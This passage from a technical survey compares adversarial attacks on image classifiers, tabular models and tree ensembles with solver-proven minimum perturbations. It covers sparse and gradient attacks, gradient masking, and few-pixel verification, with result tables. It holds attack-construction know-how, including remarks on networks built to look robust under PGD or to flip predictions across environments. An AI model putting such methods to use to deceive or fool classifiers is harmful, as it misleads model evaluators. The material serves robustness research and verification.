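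For a network, nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the attack tries several. Trying ten values with 1,000 steps each takes 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes. The result is an adversarial example if its class has changed, but its distance is only an upper bound on the smallest possible distance, because gradient steps can settle in a local minimum. In the one-ReLU network, an attack that starts at the instance never leaves it, because both terms have zero gradient there.

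### Changing only a few features

The attacks most comparable to contrastive explanations are those that change few features. The L0 distance, which counts the changed features, provides no useful gradient for a gradient-based attack, because a change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 1.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack uses gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects the scores, and changes the most influential features first. With the score 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃, it would choose x₁, the only feature in the contrastive explanation {1}. Changing x₁ alone can change the class.

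Choosing features one at a time can change more of them than necessary when they interact. Suppose another class needs 6 more points to win. Changing feature a adds 3 points, changing b or c alone adds 2, and changing b and c together adds 6. A greedy attack changes a first, then b, then c, although b and c would have been enough. The solver-based loop for contrastive explanations can't return all three, because it removes every superfluous feature.

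Other attacks replace the number of changed features with a smooth function. Heshmati and colleagues build on

Σ (1 − exp(−δᵢ² / (2σ²))),

where δᵢ is the change to feature i. With σ = 0.1, a change of 0.5 counts as almost 1 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.005. As σ shrinks, every non-zero change comes to count as 1. Their attack can also treat the three colour values of a pixel, or a block of neighbouring pixels, as a single unit.

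The count of changed features can also be rewritten exactly. *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems* (Kanzow and Weiß, 2025) does this for an objective with a fixed penalty ρ for each changed feature. It gives every feature an extra variable yᵢ ≥ 0, requires δᵢ · yᵢ = 0 and, in one version, adds ρ · yᵢ(yᵢ − 2) to the objective. If the feature stays unchanged, the best choice is yᵢ = 1, which contributes −ρ. If it changes, yᵢ has to be 0 and contributes nothing, so a changed feature adds exactly ρ more than an unchanged one. However, the method for solving the rewritten problem only looks for stationary points, where no small move gives an immediate improvement, so it doesn't guarantee the fewest changes.

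Adding a penalty to the loss for each change can give different results from limiting the number of changes. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 10 with no changes, 9 with one change and 0 with two. The best solution makes two changes if the penalty per change is below 5, and none if it is above 5. No penalty leads to exactly one change.

### When the gradient misleads

Tests on images often let an attack change up to k pixels to any colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two leading attacks for this setting. Sparse-PGD gives each pixel an adjustable weight that determines whether it belongs to the changed set. It alternates between gradient steps on these weights and on the pixels' colours, and redraws the set when progress stalls. It moves to each new candidate, even a worse one.

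Sparse-RS is a random search that needs only the model's scores. It starts with k random pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It sets each colour value of a new pixel to 0 or 1 at random and keeps the swap only if the loss improves.

The paper's first lemma concerns how far the gradient can be wrong about a single pixel. Let u be the change to a pixel with C colour channels, and g the gradient of the margin with respect to that pixel. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by g · u. If γ limits how fast the gradient itself can change, then

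|actual change − g · u| ≤ γ · C/2.

The proof follows the straight path from the old colour to the new one. After a fraction t of the path, the gradient has changed by at most γ · t · ‖u‖. The resulting errors along the path add up to at most γ · ‖u‖²/2, and ‖u‖² is at most C because no channel can change by more than 1.

Suppose γ is 0.4 for a colour pixel with three channels. The error can then be as large as 0.6. If the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.5, the margin may rise instead, but if the predicted fall is 0.8, the margin must fall by at least 0.2.

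The gradient is more reliable for small changes. If each channel changes by 8/255 instead of 1, a predicted fall of 0.5 shrinks about 32-fold to 0.016, but the largest possible error in that prediction shrinks about 1,000-fold to 0.0006.

The lemma assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but in ReLU networks this holds only within each linear piece. For example, the gradient of the one-ReLU network at (0.2, 0.3) predicts that changing both inputs to 1 will have no effect, but the change raises y from 0 to 1.

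The paper also measured the problem on networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On two networks trained to be robust, changing the pixels with the top 0.1 per cent of predicted effects should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05.

An attack can succeed with a useless gradient if it only accepts improvements. In the paper's example, an image has 1,024 pixels and the attack can change up to 20. Fifty of the pixels are helpful, and the attack needs 10 of them. If the gradient gives no information about which ones are helpful, an attack that accepts every candidate succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps. An attack that swaps random pixels and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average.

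### Proposing by gradient and accepting by loss

The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), combines the two approaches. It starts from k random pixels and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Draw new pixels to change, with a mild preference for those with the largest predicted benefit.
3. Draw equally many changed pixels to restore, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
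4. Set each colour value of the new pixels to 0 or 1 according to the sign of the gradient.
5. Run the network and keep the swap only if the loss improves. If it doesn't, avoid these pixels until a later swap succeeds or too few other pixels remain.

GRS draws each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's score in standard deviations from the mean. It uses T = 4 for new pixels (step 2) and T = 1 for pixels to restore (step 3). A pixel whose score is four standard deviations above another's is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn in step 2 and 55 times as likely in step 3. T is lower in step 3 because the gradient was more reliable there. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for pixels already changed, but 0.06 to 0.12 for new ones.

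The usual benchmark, sparse-AutoAttack, runs Sparse-RS and two versions of Sparse-PGD, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the attack failed to break, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

| Network | Pixels | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
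|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 robustness | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet, trained for L-infinity robustness | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

In 17 of the 18 main settings, GRS was at least as strong as the best single attack in the benchmark and at most one point weaker than the benchmark's three attacks combined. It was significantly stronger than the three combined in 8 settings. On CIFAR-10 it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for running the three attacks in full. Accepting only improvements mattered most, since between 9.1 and 29.2 per cent more of the test images withstood the attack when GRS accepted every candidate.

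Even the strongest attacks miss some adversarial examples. Over the 13 CIFAR-10 settings, GRS succeeded in 455 cases where the benchmark failed, and failed in 263 cases where the benchmark succeeded.

GRS doesn't look for the smallest set of pixels either. It always keeps k pixels changed and stops at its first success, so some of the changes may be unnecessary.

### Searching tree ensembles

Gradients can't guide an attack on a tree ensemble, because the scores stay constant between thresholds and jump at them, so the gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. In the iris example, lengthening the petal from 1.4 doesn't change the scores until the length reaches 2.45, where the class changes. Random restarts don't help, because no starting point has a usable gradient.

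*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) proves that attacking tree ensembles is NP-hard. The proof turns a formula with n clauses into n trees, each of which returns −n if its clause is false and 1 if it is true, so the total is positive only if every clause is true. The paper also gives an exact MILP method, which later work uses as a baseline, and a faster attack for L0.

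The faster attack repeatedly changes the single feature that helps most until the class changes. To find that feature, it searches each tree for leaves the instance could reach if one feature were different, abandoning a path as soon as it would require changing a second. Each leaf it reaches gives a feature, a range of values and the resulting change in score. Summing these changes over all the trees identifies the best feature and value without running the model for every possibility. But because the attack is greedy, it can make poor choices when features interact.

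Kantchelian and colleagues used this attack to generate more than 11 million altered digits while training a model. The model became much harder to fool in L0 but easier to fool in L1, L2 and L-infinity.

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents LT-Attack, which searches over leaves instead of inputs. Each input reaches one leaf in every tree, and all inputs that reach the same leaves form a box with a single class. The attack starts in a box whose class differs from the instance's. It then considers the boxes that differ from the current one in the leaf of just one tree. Among those whose class still differs from the instance's, it moves to the one nearest to the instance. It stops when no such box is nearer to the instance than the current one.

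Suppose a tree uses one feature and the instance has the value 0. The tree returns the other class for values between 2 and 4 and for values above 6, and the attack starts at 7. A search that moves towards the instance in small steps stops at 6, because values just below 6 have the original class. LT-Attack switches directly to the leaf for values between 2 and 4 and finishes at 2.

On a handwritten-digit model with 200 trees per class, LT-Attack took 0.24 seconds per image under the L-infinity norm, while the exact MILP method took 375 seconds. On the largest dataset, LT-Attack took 0.036 seconds and the MILP method took 52 minutes. LT-Attack always returns an adversarial example because it starts from one, but that example may not be the nearest to the original input.

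*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) speeds up attacks when there are many instances to attack. Adversarial examples for a given ensemble tend to change the same few features, so the method fixes all the other features and removes the branches that can no longer be reached. Any adversarial example found in the smaller ensemble is also valid in the full one. If the search finds none, there may still be one that changes a fixed feature.

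The query is the same as in the loop for contrastive explanations. Cascioli and colleagues applied the method to the exact MILP attack and to Veritas, a heuristic search that combines compatible leaves from different trees. The method made the attacks up to 36 times as fast, but missed an existing adversarial example in 6.4 per cent of cases on average. Searching the full ensemble after each failure preserved the guarantees of the original attack and was still up to about 7 times as fast.

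Some attacks need only the predicted class, so they work on any model. *Boundary on the Table*, by Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), describes one for tabular data. The attack makes random changes of increasing size until the class changes, then uses binary search between the last input with the original class and the first with a different one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values one at a time and keeps each move that preserves the new class. Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90 per cent.

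The final stage resembles the loop for contrastive explanations, except that it runs the model instead of calling a solver. But if moving a feature back restores the original class, the attack has tested only one input. Other values of the remaining features might still have given another class, and the solver would have found them.

There are many other attacks of this kind. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) lists genetic algorithms, particle swarms and adapted image attacks, often for use in finance or cybersecurity.

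### Access and cost

The table shows the access and computation each attack requires, excluding a final forward pass to confirm the class. T is the number of steps.

| Attack | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sign method | gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| PGD with R restarts | gradient | T · R forward and T · R backward passes |
| Minimum-distance attack with B values of λ | gradient | T · B forward and T · B backward passes |
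| Sparse-PGD or GRS | gradient | T forward and T backward passes |
| Sparse-RS | scores | T forward passes |
| HopSkipJump, a boundary search | predicted class | 100 to 632 forward passes per step |
| LT-Attack | the trees themselves | work of about 1 forward pass per step |

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes. A step of GRS then takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes and a step of Sparse-RS takes 1, while sparse-AutoAttack takes up to 7 for each step of its three attacks.

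An attacker who can see the model's scores but not its gradient can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time and rerunning the model. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, each estimate takes 785 forward passes, compared with the equivalent of 3 for an exact gradient.

### Why attacks overestimate robustness

The share of test inputs that survive an attack is an upper bound on the share for which the model is robust. The bound can be far too high if the gradients are inaccurate, a problem known as gradient masking. Some defences are designed to cause it, but Lee and Chandrakasan found that ordinary networks have it too. They identified three reasons why an attack may fail even though adversarial examples exist.

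Gradient attacks can fail when the loss is close to zero. If a two-class network's scores are 20 apart, the cross-entropy loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. At the usual 32-bit precision, the probability of the current class rounds to exactly 1, and part of the gradient is lost. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 doesn't change its predictions or its adversarial examples, but it can stop an attack from finding those examples. Attacks can avoid this problem by dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss, or by targeting the second most likely class, which makes the loss large.

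With an L-infinity limit of 4/255, aiming for the second most likely class lowered one small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 28.7 to 9.9 per cent under the sign method and from 6.3 to 0.1 per cent under PGD.

Another reason is that a perturbation switches ReLUs on or off, and the gradient then no longer describes the network. In one network, a sign step of 8/255 switched 7.7 per cent of the ReLUs. Lee and Chandrakasan keep the forward pass unchanged but replace each ReLU in the backward pass with a smooth function, log(1 + eᶻ), whose slope is never zero. This solves the one-ReLU example without restarts. At (0.2, 0.3), z is −0.5 and the slope is 0.38 for both inputs, so a single sign step with ε = 0.5 reaches (0.7, 0.8).

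The attack may also take too few steps. After 5 steps of PGD, a network with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, kept an accuracy of 7.1 per cent, while one without it kept 0.1 per cent. Taking 100 steps, the simplest remedy, reduced the first network's accuracy to below 0.1 per cent. Starting in a direction where the gradient changes quickly also helped, reducing accuracy from 7.1 per cent to between 3.6 and 4.8 per cent for the same number of backward passes.

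These problems can distort comparisons between models. In one test with PGD, a network 16 times as wide as another seemed more robust by 10.1 percentage points. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for near-zero losses and for switching units, the difference fell to 0.4 points.

A common precaution is to add an attack that doesn't use gradients. If it succeeds more often than the gradient-based attacks, the gradients are probably misleading. This happened with the CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD, where 80.5 per cent of the images survived Sparse-PGD but only 61.4 per cent survived Sparse-RS.

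These remedies reduce the overestimate but do not eliminate it. Lee and Chandrakasan tested a digit classifier for which the MILP method of Tjeng and colleagues gives the exact accuracy under attack, 52.4 per cent. With five random starts each, ordinary PGD gave 55.0 per cent and the corrected version gave 54.1 per cent, so the corrected attack still missed adversarial examples for about 1.7 per cent of the digits.

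## How large the perturbations are

An attack can return an adversarial example that is farther from the original input than necessary, and the loop for contrastive explanations can return one that changes more features than necessary. Researchers have measured both kinds of excess, mostly on small models.

### Features changed on tabular data

In their 2026 study of conjunctive counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues compared the number of features in a contrastive explanation with the number that three other methods change. They trained a boosted tree ensemble (XGBoost) and a small ReLU network on each of 21 tabular datasets. They used up to 200 inputs from each dataset, which gave 3,755 predictions to overturn for each type of model.

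The three other methods each return one input of another class:

- DiCE, which ran in its random mode, draws 1,000 random candidates and then moves changed features back towards their original values.
- Growing Spheres samples 2,000 points at a time in rings around the instance, then restores as many features as it can.
- Wachter's method minimises a distance plus a weighted penalty, much like the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its distance is L1, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1.

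DiCE and Wachter's method need a target class, so Ignatiev and colleagues ran them once for every other class and kept the result that changed the fewest features. The table gives means, and its fifth column covers only the predictions for which the other method succeeded.

| Model | Method | Successes out of 3,755 | Features changed | Features in the contrastive explanation | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
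| XGBoost | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.51 | 1.97 | 5.52 |
| XGBoost | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.59 | 1.97 | 41.13 |
| ReLU network | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 0.41 |
| ReLU network | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 | 1.88 | 27.55 |
| ReLU network | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.12 | 1.98 | 4.16 |

The formal method succeeded on every prediction. The median contrastive explanation had one feature for both types of model, while DiCE changed a median of two. In 87 per cent of cases on trees and 80 per cent on networks, the explanation had no more features than DiCE changed. On networks, however, the mean numbers of features were nearly equal.

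Wachter's method does poorly in this comparison partly because it doesn't try to limit how many features it changes. Its target probability for the new class was also set to 1, which pushes the search well past the decision boundary. Growing Spheres failed mainly on hard cases. On one dataset with 54 features, it succeeded for 99 of 150 network predictions. The contrastive explanations for those 99 averaged 8.9 features, compared with 10.8 for all 150.

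A complete conjunctive counterfactual took 2.10 seconds on average for trees and 0.31 seconds for networks, so DiCE was faster on trees and slower on networks. But these times include the second loop, which finds supporting features that an attacker doesn't need. The contrastive explanation alone took 0.78 seconds for trees and 0.06 seconds for networks. DiCE still had the lower mean on trees, although its median of 0.21 seconds was slightly above the solver's 0.18. DiCE also had to run up to ten times per prediction on datasets with many classes, whereas the solver accepted any other class.

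Ignatiev and colleagues also measured how often the other methods made unnecessary changes. For each input those methods returned, they computed an abductive explanation of its new class. All the changed features outside that explanation can return to their original values together, and the new class will remain. At least one changed feature was unnecessary in 22.6 per cent of DiCE's results on trees and 9.2 per cent on networks. In those cases, about 40 per cent of the changed features could have kept their original values. For Wachter's method, the shares of results with an unnecessary change were 99.2 per cent on trees and 82.6 per cent on networks. The true shares may be higher, since a different abductive explanation might have left out other features.

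### Where DiCE changes fewer features

DiCE had the lower mean on three of the 21 datasets for trees and on eight for networks. These are some of the largest differences:

| Dataset | Model | Features available | Changed by DiCE | In the contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twonorm | XGBoost | 20 | 2.65 | 3.46 |
| ionosphere | XGBoost | 34 | 2.31 | 2.76 |
| promoters | ReLU network | 58 | 4.20 | 6.12 |
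| zoo | ReLU network | 16 | 1.64 | 2.98 |
| wdbc | ReLU network | 30 | 2.03 | 2.90 |

DiCE changed fewer features for 60 per cent of the tree predictions on twonorm and for 81 per cent of the network predictions on promoters.

These losses occur because a subset-minimal set of features is not necessarily the smallest. The loop goes through the features in a single order and never revisits one, while DiCE tries many combinations and can find a smaller set by chance.

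Each DiCE result is a real input of another class, so the smallest contrastive explanation can't have more features than DiCE changed. On promoters, the smallest explanations must therefore average 4.20 features or fewer, which puts the loop's average of 6.12 at least 46 per cent above the minimum. Over all datasets, the loop failed to find the smallest explanation for at least 12.8 per cent of the tree predictions and 20.1 per cent of the network predictions.

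The exact excess is unknown. For trees, Ignatiev and colleagues computed the smallest sets of changed features when they listed all the nearest inputs, which took a median of 2.2 seconds. But they report only the number of these inputs, not how many features each one changed.

The comparison is also weak evidence of how the loop would compare with a strong attack. It includes none of the sparse attacks from the previous section, and DiCE's random mode doesn't use a network's gradients. The comparison doesn't measure how far each feature moved, so it doesn't show which method gives the smaller perturbation in L1, L2 or L-infinity.

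### Gradient attacks and the proven minimum

The evidence for those distances comes from exact solvers that researchers ran to check gradient-based attacks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) started from the result of a Carlini–Wagner attack and used binary search with the SMT solver Reluplex to determine the minimum distance to within 0.001.

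Their network had three hidden layers of 24 units and classified handwritten digits with 97 per cent accuracy. They tried to turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits, which made 90 cases. They repeated this on a second network with the same layout, trained on adversarial examples. The distances in the table are averages over the cases in which the solver finished.

| Training | Distance | Cases finished | Attack | Proven minimum | Average reduction |
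|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| adversarial | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| adversarial | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

A reduction of 11.6 per cent means that the attack's distance was about 13 per cent larger than necessary. The second row has too few cases to support a conclusion. Even the first row may not be typical, because the solver tended to finish on the easier cases. The attack's average distance was 0.063 over all 90 cases, so it must have been about 0.08 over the 52 that the solver left unfinished.

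In many cases the smallest possible perturbation was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the true nearest example, the attack reached it, but random moves hardly helped. If the attack did poorly on an image for one target digit, it usually did poorly for the others too.

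The attack was more reliable for comparing the two networks. In the 35 cases that the solver finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average proven minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.180, a factor of 4.3. In seven of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer.

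Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran a much larger comparison in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They tried six attacks, including PGD, Carlini–Wagner and the sign method, as well as random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example that any of the seven methods found. They then computed the true minimum L-infinity distance with the MILP method of Tjeng and colleagues. The test covered about 2,250 digits and as many small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with nine networks for each dataset.

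The seven methods together overshot the minimum by an average of 4.1 per cent on digits and 2.2 per cent on photographs. For 80 per cent of the digits and 98 per cent of the photographs, the excess was less than 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A faster setting, mostly with 200 iterations instead of several thousand, gave averages of 4.7 and 2.0 per cent, so the extra iterations made almost no difference.

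Several differences may explain why these gaps are smaller than the one from 2017. Seven methods were used, so one could succeed where another failed. Each could target the nearest class, whereas Carlini and colleagues prescribed the new class. The networks were also shallow, with one or two hidden layers, and those for photographs classified only 32 to 56 per cent of images correctly. The averages exclude 12 per cent of the digits and 16 per cent of the photographs, for which the solver did not prove a minimum within the time limit, which was 120 seconds for a trial run and two hours for the main one.

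The excess was also predictable. A straight line relating the attacks' distance to the true minimum accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation on average, so dividing the attacks' distance by a suitable constant gives a good estimate of the minimum. For any one input, however, an adversarial example may lie closer than the estimate.

The fast setting took about eight hours on a desktop computer, or roughly 0.7 seconds for each combination of image and network. The solver runs, the slower attacks and all the trial runs together took 45,000 core-hours, or more than an hour of one processor core for each combination.

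### Adversarial examples that an attack misses

An excess of a few per cent matters when the question is whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed limit ε. An attack that always overshoots by 4 per cent misses every input whose smallest adversarial perturbation is between about 0.96ε and ε. The number of such inputs depends on the network, and training for robustness against perturbations of size ε can leave many in this range.

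Tjeng and colleagues measured this by running both PGD and their exact solver on the whole test set for four digit networks. Each network had 4,804 ReLUs, and all were trained to be provably robust, but for different perturbation limits. The solver determined whether each image was vulnerable. The error rates in the table include images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. The fifth column excludes those images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images for which PGD failed to find an adversarial example.

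| ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed | Solver time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% | 5.1 |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% | 5.1 |

PGD rarely failed when the nearest adversarial example was well within ε, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance to that example approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to PGD's random starting point. Fewer starts lead to an adversarial example when the adversarial examples occupy only a small part of the allowed region, near its edge. They point out that someone could train a network so that as many minimum distances as possible fall just below ε, which would make the network look robust when tested with PGD even though it isn't.

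More restarts and better losses reduce misses, as Lee and Chandrakasan's corrected attack did. The 2017 figures therefore understate what a careful attacker can do today, but they show where the misses occur.

With a time limit, a solver can also find fewer adversarial examples than a gradient attack. For the network with ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues repeated the test with GLPK, a free MILP solver much slower than the commercial one they normally used. GLPK ran out of time on almost 4 per cent of the images and found adversarial examples or existing errors for only 3.50 per cent, compared with 4.11 per cent for PGD. The GLPK test established only that the true figure was between 3.50 and 7.30 per cent.

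Even the commercial solver could not determine the exact error under attack for some networks. On one with 500 ReLUs, PGD gave an error of 11.5 per cent, but the solver could only narrow the true figure to between 14.4 and 30.8 per cent, because it reached the 20-minute limit on 16 per cent of the images. After Tjeng and colleagues set most of the smallest weights to zero, the range narrowed to between 15.0 and 18.3 per cent, while the error without an attack rose by only 0.04 percentage points.

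Faster certification methods prove that no adversarial example lies within some distance of the input, but that distance can be far shorter than the true minimum. On two small digit networks, the best L-infinity lower bound from the fast methods of the time was less than half the true minimum. An attack that overshoots the minimum by 13 per cent gives a much closer estimate, although it doesn't prove that no closer adversarial example exists.

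### How many pixels must change

A proof that no three pixels can change the class means that every contrastive explanation of the image contains at least four pixels. Such proofs are hard to obtain. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, and each chosen pixel may take any value, so the bounds on the network's outputs are wide. According to *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025), an earlier way of computing such bounds often failed to prove robustness even to changing a single pixel.

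*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of checks by testing large groups of pixels at once. If no change to the pixels in a group alters the class, no change to a smaller set within it does either. Each set of ε pixels therefore only has to lie within at least one group. For example, the groups {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} contain all six pairs of four pixels. The paper's verifier, CoVerD, was up to 5.1 times as fast on average as earlier work.

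*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added a way to rule out sets of pixels before choosing every pixel in them. Suppose the current class leads by 6.5 points, and changing each of five pixels can reduce the lead by at most 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 points respectively. If two pixels may change, the bound on the total reduction is 7 points, which doesn't rule out a change of class. The method then takes each pixel in turn and assumes it is one of the two.

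| Pixel assumed to change | Largest possible loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | undecided |
| 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | undecided |
| 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 | safe |
| 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | safe |
| 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | safe |

Every pair that contains pixel 3, 4 or 5 is now safe. Only {1, 2} remains of the ten pairs, and a MILP solver can check it exactly. In a real network, the bounds also tighten with each assumption. FocusBranch combines this kind of splitting with CoVerD's groups, and first tests a sample of cases to choose the mixture that should take the least time.

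Deng and colleagues tested the method on 13 networks that classify digits, clothing and colour photographs. They first looked for attacks, mostly with σ-zero, a gradient-based L0 attack, and recorded the smallest number of pixels known to change each image's class. They then tried to prove that the remaining images had no adversarial example within the limit on changed pixels. The time limit was 30 minutes, or an hour for the largest network.

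| Pixels allowed to change | Cases without a known attack | Proved to have none | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

A case is one image on one network. At five pixels, the best version of CoVerD proved only 375 of the 740.

Deng and colleagues studied verification, but their counts can also be used to judge the attacks. On the 11 networks they tested at every limit, 940 cases had no known attack at a limit of three pixels, and the method proved that none existed. At a limit of four, the number of cases without a known attack drops to 849, so the best known attack in the other 91 changes exactly four pixels, which is the true minimum. In another 109 cases, the best known attack changes five pixels. Only ten proofs failed at four pixels, so at least 99 of these 109 attacks are provably the smallest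 possible.

For six pixels or more, the counts are inconclusive because too many proofs failed. The attacks may be just as good there, or smaller perturbations may exist in the unproven cases. These 11 networks are also small, with 384 to 4,504 neurons, and five were adversarially trained for L0.

Proving a result for three pixels took less than 17 seconds on average on each of these networks. For five pixels, successful proofs averaged 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, on a server with four high-end graphics processors. Proving a result for three pixels on the largest network, which has 34,688 neurons, took 13 minutes on average. There is little evidence for colour photographs, where the method proved four of five cases at three pixels.

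### Exact minimum distances for trees

For tree ensembles, the MILP method of Kantchelian and colleagues finds the nearest adversarial example under L0 and the other distances. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) treats it as the strongest attack by someone who knows the model, but notes that finding a single example can take up to an hour. This is too slow for adversarial training, which needs many examples.

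The minimum perturbation can be computed in polynomial time in the special case where every tree consists of a single comparison. Each tree then depends on one feature, so the effects of different features add up, as they do in a linear classifier. Andriushchenko and Hein showed this result in 2019, as Zhang and colleagues mention.

### Measured gaps and times

In the final table, the fifth column gives the time the method takes to produce its result, and the last column gives the time a solver takes to establish the minimum or the exact error. Times are means unless stated otherwise, and they come from different computers, so only large differences are meaningful. An empty cell does not mean zero. The table has no results for ImageNet networks, which the sparse attacks in the previous section targeted.

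| Method | Models | Distance | Gap to the proven minimum | Time per input | Solver's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | XGBoost, tabular data | L0 | not the smallest in at least 13% of cases | 0.78 s | 2.2 s (median) |
| Contrastive explanation | ReLU networks, tabular data | L0 | not the smallest in at least 20% of cases | 0.06 s | |
| DiCE, random mode | XGBoost, tabular data | L0 | not the smallest in at least 23% of cases | 0.48 s | 2.2 s (median) |
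| DiCE, random mode | ReLU networks, tabular data | L0 | not the smallest in at least 9% of cases | 0.41 s | |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | small digit networks | L-infinity | about 13% | | |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | small digit network, adversarially trained | L1 | about 7% | | |
| Best of seven methods | small digit networks | L-infinity | 4.1–4.7% | about 0.7 s (fast setting) | about an hour on one core, including attacks and trials |
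| Best of seven methods | small CIFAR-10 networks | L-infinity | 2.0–2.2% | about 0.7 s (fast setting) | about an hour on one core, including attacks and trials |
| PGD with a fixed limit | provably robust digit networks | L-infinity | misses 11–43% of vulnerable images | | 3.5–7.3 s |
| Best known attack, four pixels | small image networks | L0 | none in 91 of 91 cases | | under 17 s |
| Best known attack, five pixels | small image networks | L0 | none in at least 99 of 109 cases | | 0.5–135 s |
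| LT-Attack | tree ensemble, digits | L-infinity | | 0.24 s | 375 s |

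## Checking the result and combining the methods

A solver's adversarial example is exact for the model encoded as constraints, which may differ slightly from the model in use. The example may also be an input that could never occur. Checking for both problems takes little time compared with the search.

### Tolerances and the deployed model

The constraints describe a network in real numbers. The deployed network computes in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The order may depend on the processor and software, and Szász and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this. They describe a network whose predictions flip in one deployment environment. A verifier that checks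 only the real-number model cannot detect the flip. More precise arithmetic in the solver doesn't help unless the deployed model uses it too. The final check therefore has to run in the environment where the model will operate.

MILP solvers introduce another small error, because they accept solutions that violate a constraint by up to a set tolerance. A class change they report could therefore be a result of that tolerance alone. In their 2026 study of tabular data, Ignatiev and colleagues guarded against this by requiring the new class to lead by at least 0.0001, which was 10,000 times the solver's tolerance. They also ran every witness through the original network.

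Even so, 35.1 per cent of the witnesses for ReLU networks had a lead of about 0.0001. A solver that only has to satisfy a condition may stop at a point that barely satisfies it. The class changes there, but rounding one feature to two decimal places could change it back.

The remedy is the optional MILP call, which gives the new class the largest possible lead and took 4 milliseconds on average. Ignatiev and colleagues don't report how many witnesses remained near the threshold, but their conjunctive counterfactuals show the effect indirectly. The share that guaranteed the new class for the witness alone fell from 21.8 per cent before the call to 11.8 per cent after it. The drop varied widely between datasets, from 56.6 to 11.3 per cent on one about appendicitis but only from 71 to 66 per cent on one about the space shuttle.

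Maximising the lead can make the perturbation much larger than necessary. A compromise is to choose a lead τ and look for the nearest input that achieves it. For the classifier with the score 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ and the instance (1, 1, 1), the L-infinity distance is then

(2 + τ)/6.

A lead of 0.06 increases the distance only from 0.333 to 0.343. To choose τ, one can run a sample of inputs through both the solver's version of the model and the deployed one, and set τ well above the largest difference between their scores.

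### Inputs that could really occur

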